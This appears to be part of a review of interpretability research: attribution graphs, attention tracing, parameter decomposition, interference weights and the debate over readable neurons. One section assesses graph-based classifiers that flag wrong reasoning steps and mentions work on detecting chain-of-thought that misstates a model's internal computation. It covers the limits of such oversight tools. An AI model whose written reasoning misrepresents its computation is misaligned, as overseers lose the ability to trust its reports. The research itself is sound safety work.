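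Some of the addition features also work outside simple sums. The 6-and-9 feature was active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Haiku also reuses these features inside longer calculations. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but other features detect that the expression continues, and later features use the 9 as an intermediate result in computing 27.

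### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from readable nodes rather than error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. The replacement score is stricter because gaps compound along a path. If each node gets 80 percent of its input from readable nodes, only 64 percent of the influence at the end of a two-link chain leads back to the prompt.

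On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 percent of the influence began at error terms. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers the scores further when the removed nodes are counted as errors. The scores below count them this way and are for a prompt about an acronym.

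| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

These scores measure how much the graph leaves out, not whether its arrows are right. To test the arrows, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and those the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean an identical direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

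Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and it depends on what they found satisfying. The published cases all come from that quarter, so the Dallas example illustrates what the method can show but is a poor guide to how often it works. Even in the published cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

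The method fails completely on some prompts. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered a question about a particular person, researchers have to know that these features could have been active. They found this out by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

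### Why attention goes where it does

Fixing the attention scores makes the sums simple but leaves out an important part of the reasoning. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why the heads attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but leaves out the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct.

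Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this part four months later. Before a head turns its scores into shares of attention, the score for position i attending to position j is:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ × W_QK × x(j)

W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. If both residual vectors are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a feature p at position i and a feature q at position j:

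contribution of a pair = a(p) × a(q) × (v(p)ᵀ × W_QK × v(q))

Here a is a feature's activation and v its direction. Constant and error terms make up the rest.

In the multiple-choice example, the largest contributions came from "correct answer" features at option B. They interacted with features at the end of the prompt that signal a multiple-choice answer is due, and with a constant term that makes these heads attend to correct answers in any context. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features at B and adding them to the other options. In the Aunt Sally example, removing a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what the heads could match made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts.

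To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They suspect they needed that many because of self-repair. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

The extension uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the exact prompt. It also explains the score at one position without automatically showing why competing positions scored lower. Researchers can now trace both halves of a layer, but with less certainty about the MLP half than with the original graphs.

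### Reading graphs by hand and by machine

The simple diagram of the Dallas prompt depends on how people chose to label and group the features. One feature in the "say Austin" group is most active on text about landmarks in central Texas. Lindsey and colleagues put it in that group because its strongest effect on the output is to promote "Austin", but someone else might have put it in the Texas group. Grouping is hard to avoid because features are often narrower than the concepts people want to discuss. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

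Labels can also be wrong. In the addition study, the researchers at first thought the 6-and-9 feature detected sums ending in 5, and they noticed the mistake only because they could test every problem. They had no such check for the Texas or refusal features. The work is also slow. According to Anthropic, even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to understand.

Each graph also explains only one prompt. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three reduced graphs. The transcoder's weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle give a general account, but many of the largest are interference weights between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by looking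 only at features active on addition problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and this is the closest the method has come to a general algorithm.

Other groups can now run the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building graphs on open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to an open model that also processes images, though human experts still worked out the final circuits.

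In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and had another language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. Annotating a heavily reduced graph this way cost about five cents, whereas a person may need one to two hours.

They tested this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The automated method found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, the graph had suitable features that the method missed, and in one it had none. GPT-5 mini was given the question and could have inferred the state from it, so a group labelled "Texas" is not enough to show that Gemma used Texas. But suppressing these groups in Gemma lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying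 them raised it, even on questions Gemma had got wrong.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a fully automated method and also found a Texas group between Dallas and Austin in Llama 3.1 8B. Their graphs consist of neurons instead of transcoder features, but this is the best evidence that the Dallas result is not a lucky example or specific to Haiku.

For graphs on other topics, Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups were coherent. They gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to pick the member of that group from ten features. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for groups that the automated method made from the 50 most influential features, 67 percent for groups made by people, and 22 percent for random groups. The test does not measure whether the groups match the model's computation. People also use information that the automated method ignores, such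 as where each feature sits in the network and what it affects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by their activity on a set of related prompts.

On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Searching for unknown mechanisms also yielded little. Patel and colleagues generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a model select the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "of the Flathead River". Automation makes it practical to check graphs for a known pattern on many prompts, but someone still has to decide whether a new pattern means anything.

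### Whether a graph can reveal a wrong step

An overseer might not need to read a graph if its general properties showed that something had gone wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

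The table shows the chance that each method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best baselines used only the model's output scores, while the probes used its average activations during the step.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Better of two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
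| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the baselines miss. But the probes hardly did better than guessing, so a stronger probe might close some of the gap. The classifier also used the probability of the model's output and how spread out its predictions were, neither of which requires a graph.

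The shape of the graph contributed least to the classifier's score. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of how nodes connect lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9 percent, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.3 percent. The classifier seems to rely more on which features are active, and how strongly, than on the structure of the reasoning.

It also learned signs of error that are specific to each task. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 percent on school mathematics, below the best baseline. After training on school mathematics, it scored 45.8 percent on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. So the method can recognise kinds of failure in its training data, but an overseer couldn't count on it to detect a new kind.

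False alarms are another obstacle. If the classifier were set to catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 percent of the correct ones in arithmetic and about 79 percent in the other two tasks. Only 0.2 percent of the logic steps were wrong, so among 100,000 such steps it would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

The graphs were more useful for finding the cause of a particular mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the warning to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

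These two repairs show that a graph can sometimes lead to a part of the model that causes an error, but they don't show how often it would. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses similar graphs to find written reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. Building a graph for every step takes so much computing that Zhao and colleagues present their own method as a research tool rather than a practical way to check a model's reasoning.

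## Reading the weights themselves

An attribution graph explains a single prompt, and its nodes usually belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the first. The algorithm a model applies to every prompt is in its weights, and recordings of its activations may not be enough to identify it. Suppose one part of a network receives two numbers, a and b, and in all the recordings each is 0 or 1. The part outputs 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. It could be computing a × b or ReLU(a + b − 1), because both formulas fit all four cases. But if an unusual prompt makes both numbers 3, a × b gives 9 and the other formula gives 5. Researchers could find out which formula the part uses by reading its weights, but not by collecting more recordings of the usual kind.

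Transcoders and similar imitations have the same weakness. They have many more units than the layers they replace, and the units are of a different kind, so they can match a layer's outputs using computations the layer could not perform. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it hard to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar text, or to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the weights.

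The weights are also hard to read because nothing in a matrix marks where one computation ends and another begins. Some researchers therefore split the matrices into new pieces. Others have gone back to studying single neurons, which much of the field had given up on.

### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures how much of the input lies along one direction and writes that amount along another:

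output = (v · x) × u

Here x is the input, v is the direction the matrix reads, and u is the direction it writes. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but there are many ways to split it. Take a matrix that copies two numbers, a and b, without changing them:

| Split | One piece writes | The other piece writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | (a, 0) | (0, b) | (a, b) |
| By average and difference | ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) | ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) | (a, b) |

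There is no basis in the matrix itself for preferring either split. But suppose the network only ever receives (1, 1) or (1, −1). Splitting by position then requires both pieces for every input, while the other split requires only the average piece for (1, 1) and only the difference piece for (1, −1). Parameter decomposition uses a model's data in this way to choose among the possible splits.

The method has three requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each piece should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one piece.

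An input doesn't need a piece if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when the unneeded pieces are removed in any combination, including partly, because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as needed.

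This strict rule excludes decompositions that give the right answers without reflecting how the network works. For example, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example that reproduces only that example's answer. Every answer would be right with all the other pieces switched off, but switching some of them back on would make the answers wrong.

### Three ways to test which pieces matter

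In 2025, researchers introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's parameters into components. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much memory for anything but toy networks.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later that year, replaced these large components with rank-one pieces and the gradient estimates with actual removals. A helper network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token position. During training, software rebuilds each matrix with random multipliers:

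rebuilt matrix = sum over pieces c of m(c) × u(c)v(c)ᵀ, with m(c) between g(c) and 1

A piece with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals.

However, random removals can miss harmful combinations. Suppose 500 unneeded pieces each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing each piece with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.16, because most of the effects cancel. But removing only the 500 pieces that raise the score lowers it by 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore also searches for the removals that do the most damage. It adds a penalty for pieces that many inputs need, which discourages merging unrelated jobs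 into one piece.

These methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, although researchers don't always understand toy networks as well as they think. One toy network used to test APD seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's surprisingly good performance to an unintended mixing of its inputs. The performance advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

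### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer they had trained on ordinary text, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embedding table, into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of the pieces did anything, and on average 205 mattered at each token position.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have produced an equally good model.

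| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the selected pieces leave out much of what the model learned late in training, even though the losses look close together. The decomposition also withstands only a limited adversarial search. The divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore ruin the output.

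Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect full resistance, because a determined adversary can add up harmless noise from parts of the network that an input doesn't use. But they can't say how much resistance is enough, and the amount matters for their larger goal of combining explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. If the pieces needed for one prompt disturb another, the two explanations can't simply be combined.

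The evidence is also mixed on whether the pieces reflect only the network. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available pieces didn't increase the number that the method used, whereas transcoders split their features into narrower ones when given more capacity. But *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of two VPD runs on the same model from different random starting points. After each piece was matched with its closest counterpart in the other run, the average similarity of their directions was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. Some of the pieces therefore depend on the run as well as on the network.

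### Attention that several heads share

VPD treats attention and MLP matrices the same way, which is an advantage over transcoders. Attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix, which sets the features a position attends to, and a key matrix, which sets the features each position is matched on. VPD splits both matrices into pieces, so each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix.

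In layer 1 of the small model, one such pair makes the heads attend to recent tokens. It operates in most of the layer's heads, and removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The pair, rather than a single head, is therefore the unit responsible for this behavior. Researchers would usually credit the behavior to a single "previous token head", and one head in the layer does put about 60 percent of its attention on the token just before.

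Another pair detects phrases such as "it is". Its query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and its key piece responds to "it". The detector is crude, since it also links an "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This flaw is useful evidence that the researchers didn't simply guess the rule, because a guess would probably have been cleaner.

### Six pieces or 150

To follow a computation through all the layers, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs with the pieces as nodes. They made two versions of a graph that shows why the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent after "The princess lost". For the first, they looked for the fewest pieces that produced "her" when all the others were removed. For the second, the pieces also had to produce "her" whichever combination of the others an adversary removed.

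| Graph | Pieces | Probability of "her" with all other pieces removed | Probability of "her" under adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 90% | below 0.05% |
| With adversary | 150 | 100% | 44% |

Together, the six pieces give a simple explanation of the prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and others encode the pattern that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". However, they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, which is a reason for caution. They leave out the parts of the model that favour other words, and the parts that normally counteract them.

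Most published methods for finding circuits remove as much as they can without using an adversary to test the result. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many of these circuits are misleadingly small for the same reason. This fits the results of Hadad and colleagues, whose verifier rejected most of the circuits found with sample images alone. But an adversary that exploits noise can make a piece look necessary when it isn't. The figure of 150 may therefore be too high, and nobody has read all 150 pieces.

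The pieces in the simple story have the expected effects. When the researchers removed one piece that carries gender information from the full model, its top prediction became "his". They also ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces found for "The prince lost", and the model again predicted "his". This suggests the model uses the male pronoun by default.

A graph for closing a bracket is closer to reasoning in steps. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 55 percent. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the open bracket to "v", where it helps trigger a query piece in layer 2 that searches earlier tokens for an opening mark. The second attention step therefore depends partly on the result of the first. When the researchers removed the attention output of layer 2 at that position, the model still tended to predict a closing bracket but could no longer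 match its type. The probability of ">" fell to 2 percent, and that of ")" rose from 8 to 28 percent.

These graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt. They don't give the rule for combining several pieces inside a neuron, so nobody could compute the model's answer from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recovered the algorithm.

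They also edited the model by hand, using a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon such as ":)". They changed the piece's write direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, so the result is stronger evidence that they understood the piece than that decomposition is the best way to edit models. They had also chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have several pieces devoted to them.

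### Decomposing one skill at a time

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of computing, and researchers often care about only one behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a targeted version of VPD in July 2026. Running ordinary VPD on only the relevant text doesn't work well, because that text uses only some of the directions in activation space. The pieces are then unconstrained in the other directions, so removing one has unpredictable effects elsewhere.

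Their solution trains on two streams of text, a target stream for the behaviour of interest and another for everything else. Each matrix gets an extra catch-all piece that holds whatever isn't needed for the target text. During training, an adversary removes some or all of this piece on the target text, so the small pieces have to account for the model's behaviour there without it. The catch-all stays in place on other text.

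They first applied this to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7 percent of the computing needed for the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made only of those pieces predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other programming languages and on English, where it mostly repeated "the". Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

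A stricter test used a 12-layer model that had memorised the usual Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of pieces that seemed to store these endings and swapped their write directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most of its other predictions hardly changed. The pieces had not been trained to work after such a swap, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so the success is unlikely to come from the method or from choosing favourable examples.

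But memorised endings are much easier to find than a chain of facts. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that a decomposition may miss mechanisms when several do the same job. If a model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct link from Dallas, a few pieces from one route might be enough to reproduce the answer, and the other route could be left unnoticed in the catch-all.

### Doubts about larger models

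Even the 12-layer model is only about the size of GPT-2's smallest version. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on single matrices from larger models and compared it with their own method. To test whether a piece had a coherent meaning, they showed a language model four texts that activated the piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

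| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than random ones. This test comes from the developers of a rival method and covers one matrix per model, so better settings might help VPD. Still, it is a serious warning that the results on a small model may not carry over to larger ones.

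Their method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, whereas VPD has to learn from the final prediction, which is many layers away in a deep model. In exchange, their method no longer requires the pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination. They point out that transcoders are a special case of their approach, so its pieces could share the transcoders' weakness of imitating a layer's output through a different computation.

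Removing the pieces they found does have specific effects, though. In Qwen3 8B, removing the pieces linked to one feature affected that feature far more selectively than removing random pieces did. They also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and found among them parts of a known circuit for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, along with the connections between its heads.

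### Connections that do no useful work

Even with good pieces or features, researchers would still have to read the connections between them. Many of these connections are interference weights, which link unrelated features only because their directions overlap in the narrow residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), from Anthropic, studied these weights in an artificial network.

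*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) showed such a connection in a trained transformer. The model had one layer, 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 entries. It could complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

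To tell useful connections from accidental ones, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A connection's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions on average. For a connection that adds an amount a to the score of one token with probability p, it comes to about:

effectiveness = ½ × a² × p × (1 − p), averaged over text

Suppose a connection adds 3 to the score of "utions", but other parts of the model lower that score so much that the token's probability is only one in a million. The connection's effectiveness is about 0.0000045. A connection that adds only 1 to the score of "E", at a probability of 20 percent, has an effectiveness of 0.08, almost 18,000 times as high.

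Helpfulness is how much removing the connection raises the model's loss, and it is negative if the loss falls. This is the more direct measure of whether a connection is useful, but it takes far more computing because most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others.

Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, and they had much larger effects than any harmful one. In the middle range, helpful and harmful connections were mixed. Strength alone was a poor guide. It worked well for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but not for one that responds to the ends of French and other European words. That feature's strongest connections were to Arabic characters.

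Strong connections can also mislead when they cancel each other out. A feature that detects new lines in code got its largest positive inputs from a token's position, as if it were counting. A second path through the attention layer supplied almost exactly the opposite amounts, so position had little effect. Sorting the connections by effectiveness identified the newline and whitespace tokens that mattered.

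Removing ineffective connections raised the model's loss only slightly, but left too many connections to read. The model has about 331 million connections between tokens, positions and features when they are listed individually, over 100 times as many as its weights. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 percent and raise the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million connections, in a model with a single layer. Nearly half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average, so a better measure of usefulness would not shorten the list by much. They think the solution is to use better units, such as groups of tokens that belong to the same language or part of speech.

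### The case for single neurons

Neurons are units that the network already has, but the main objection to using them is that many seem to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the leading explanation for such neurons, and it is the reason researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread them. In one example, the signal from a clean car detector seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer, and researchers assumed that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata looked again and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored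 this way.

Cammarata blames the mixed neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on faults in its design, made worse by weak tools for interpreting them. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its design, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This is good evidence against the simple form of superposition, which predicts that a network with fewer neurons will pack more unrelated features into each one.

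On this account, many of the remaining mixtures are families of related meanings that grew during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Language models are the more important case. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as one pole. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

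Cammarata says the exact figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and what counts as a single function. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages. If "related" is defined loosely enough, almost any mixture of topics could count as a family. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts how it responds to new text.

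### Testing what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team, which includes Cammarata, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that also employs several of VPD's developers. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, so it is not strictly a dense network. However, Cammarata reports that dense and MoE models look roughly similar in this respect.

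They first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations in every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Most of what neurons do therefore happens when they are strongly active, and strong activations are also the easiest for people to describe. But a small rise in loss can reflect a larger decline in what the model has learned. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, random removals raised the loss by about 5 percent, which was equivalent to undoing almost three-quarters of the training.

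They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes according to which parts of the network drive the neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons and tested them experimentally. Given only a description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely close to the subject described. A harder test is to simulate the neuron token by token and replace its real values with the simulated ones. Where neurons were strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. If removing one raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible repair undid 8 of them, the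 simulated values would undo about 5.8. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output vector into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated in topic, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

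This figure covers only what neurons output, which is narrower than the original complaint about mixed neurons. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so one that responds to many unrelated inputs can still have a clear output. An overseer who sees that the "John" neuron is active learns which word the model is more likely to produce, but not whether that word refers to a hacker's tool or an evangelist.

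### What remains of superposition

Ait Hou and Hwa's *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) supports part of Cammarata's diagnosis. They note that a neuron may respond to both lenders and riversides simply because it responds to the word "bank". Standard measures count such overlaps as superposition.

Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that odd mixtures of meanings recur across models with different designs and training. If networks packed unrelated features together at random, different models should not share the same mixtures, so the finding is evidence against random packing. It is also evidence against the view that networks are clean, because many of the shared mixtures make no obvious sense but still influence what the models do.

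Some evidence suggests that a single neuron is too small a unit of analysis. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds features from neurons that tend to be active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than features from sparse autoencoders did. The same neurons recur in related groups, which fits the idea of families of meaning, but the useful concept often belongs to the group. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

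The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" is harder to explain away. Turner and colleagues published it before Cammarata's essay, but it bears directly on the dispute. The connection runs from an input token to an output token without passing through any neuron, and the meaning of both ends is certain. It exists because thousands of tokens have to share a stream with 256 entries, so cleaner neurons would not remove it. Large models have the same bottleneck, so the output directions of their neurons have to overlap too.

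The two positions are therefore partly compatible. Individual neurons may be much easier to read than researchers believed, even though the stream that carries signals between them is crowded. The calculation of noise in wide networks showed that this overlap adds little noise as long as few neurons are strongly active at once, and the results on weak activations suggest that few are. Low noise protects the model's predictions, but anyone trying to read the algorithm from the connections still has to separate the useful ones from the accidental ones.

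### From readable neurons to readable reasoning

Readable neurons would remove one source of doubt from claims about reasoning, because a graph of the model's own neurons contains none of the errors a transcoder makes in imitating the model. Arora and colleagues found their Texas group in such a graph. Suppressing or activating a neuron also changes the original model directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

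But a step in a chain of reasoning rarely depends on one neuron alone. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable, but as many partial contributions. To explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, a researcher would still have to show how those contributions add up, which of them the answer depends on, and how attention moved them to the right position. Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so descriptions of them leave out attention.

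This gap can be large even in small networks. In ARC's 432-weight network, a formula matched the activity of four neurons almost perfectly without fully explaining how the weights produced it. Nanda and colleagues could explain modular addition because they had an algorithm that explained what all the neurons were for. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for how a language model answers two-hop questions, and cataloguing neurons would not provide one.

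The amount of work is another obstacle, since a four-layer model may use 150 pieces to predict one pronoun. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

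## How dense networks compare with modular and sparse ones

Researchers could avoid some of this work by building networks that are easier to read. They can divide a network into parts with separate jobs, make every prediction pass through named concepts, or allow so few connections that a person can follow them. These designs reveal things researchers would otherwise have to recover, but all of them leave some of the computation hidden, and several make the network less capable or require more computing power.

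### Modules arranged by the question

*Neural Module Networks* (2015), by Jacob Andreas and colleagues, introduced an early modular design for answering questions about images. Software analyses the grammar of a question and turns it into a layout, which specifies the small networks to run and how to connect them. As *Visual Question Answering* (2016) explains, "Is this a truck?" needs only one piece of information from the image, but "How many objects are to the left of the toaster?" needs several steps. The second question therefore gets a longer layout.

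The small networks are called modules. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes five types. Most exchange attention maps, which mark the relevant regions of the image.

| Module | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find | image | attention map |
| Transform | attention map | attention map for a different region |
| Combine | two attention maps | one merged map |
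| Describe | image and attention map | answer |
| Measure | attention map | answer about presence or number |

To count the objects to the left of a toaster, a modular network's layout might use "find" to mark the toaster, "transform" to move the attention to its left, and "measure" to count the objects there. If the attention map from "find" marks a kettle instead, anyone who looks at the map can see that the first step went wrong. Finding the same error in a dense network would take probes or patching.

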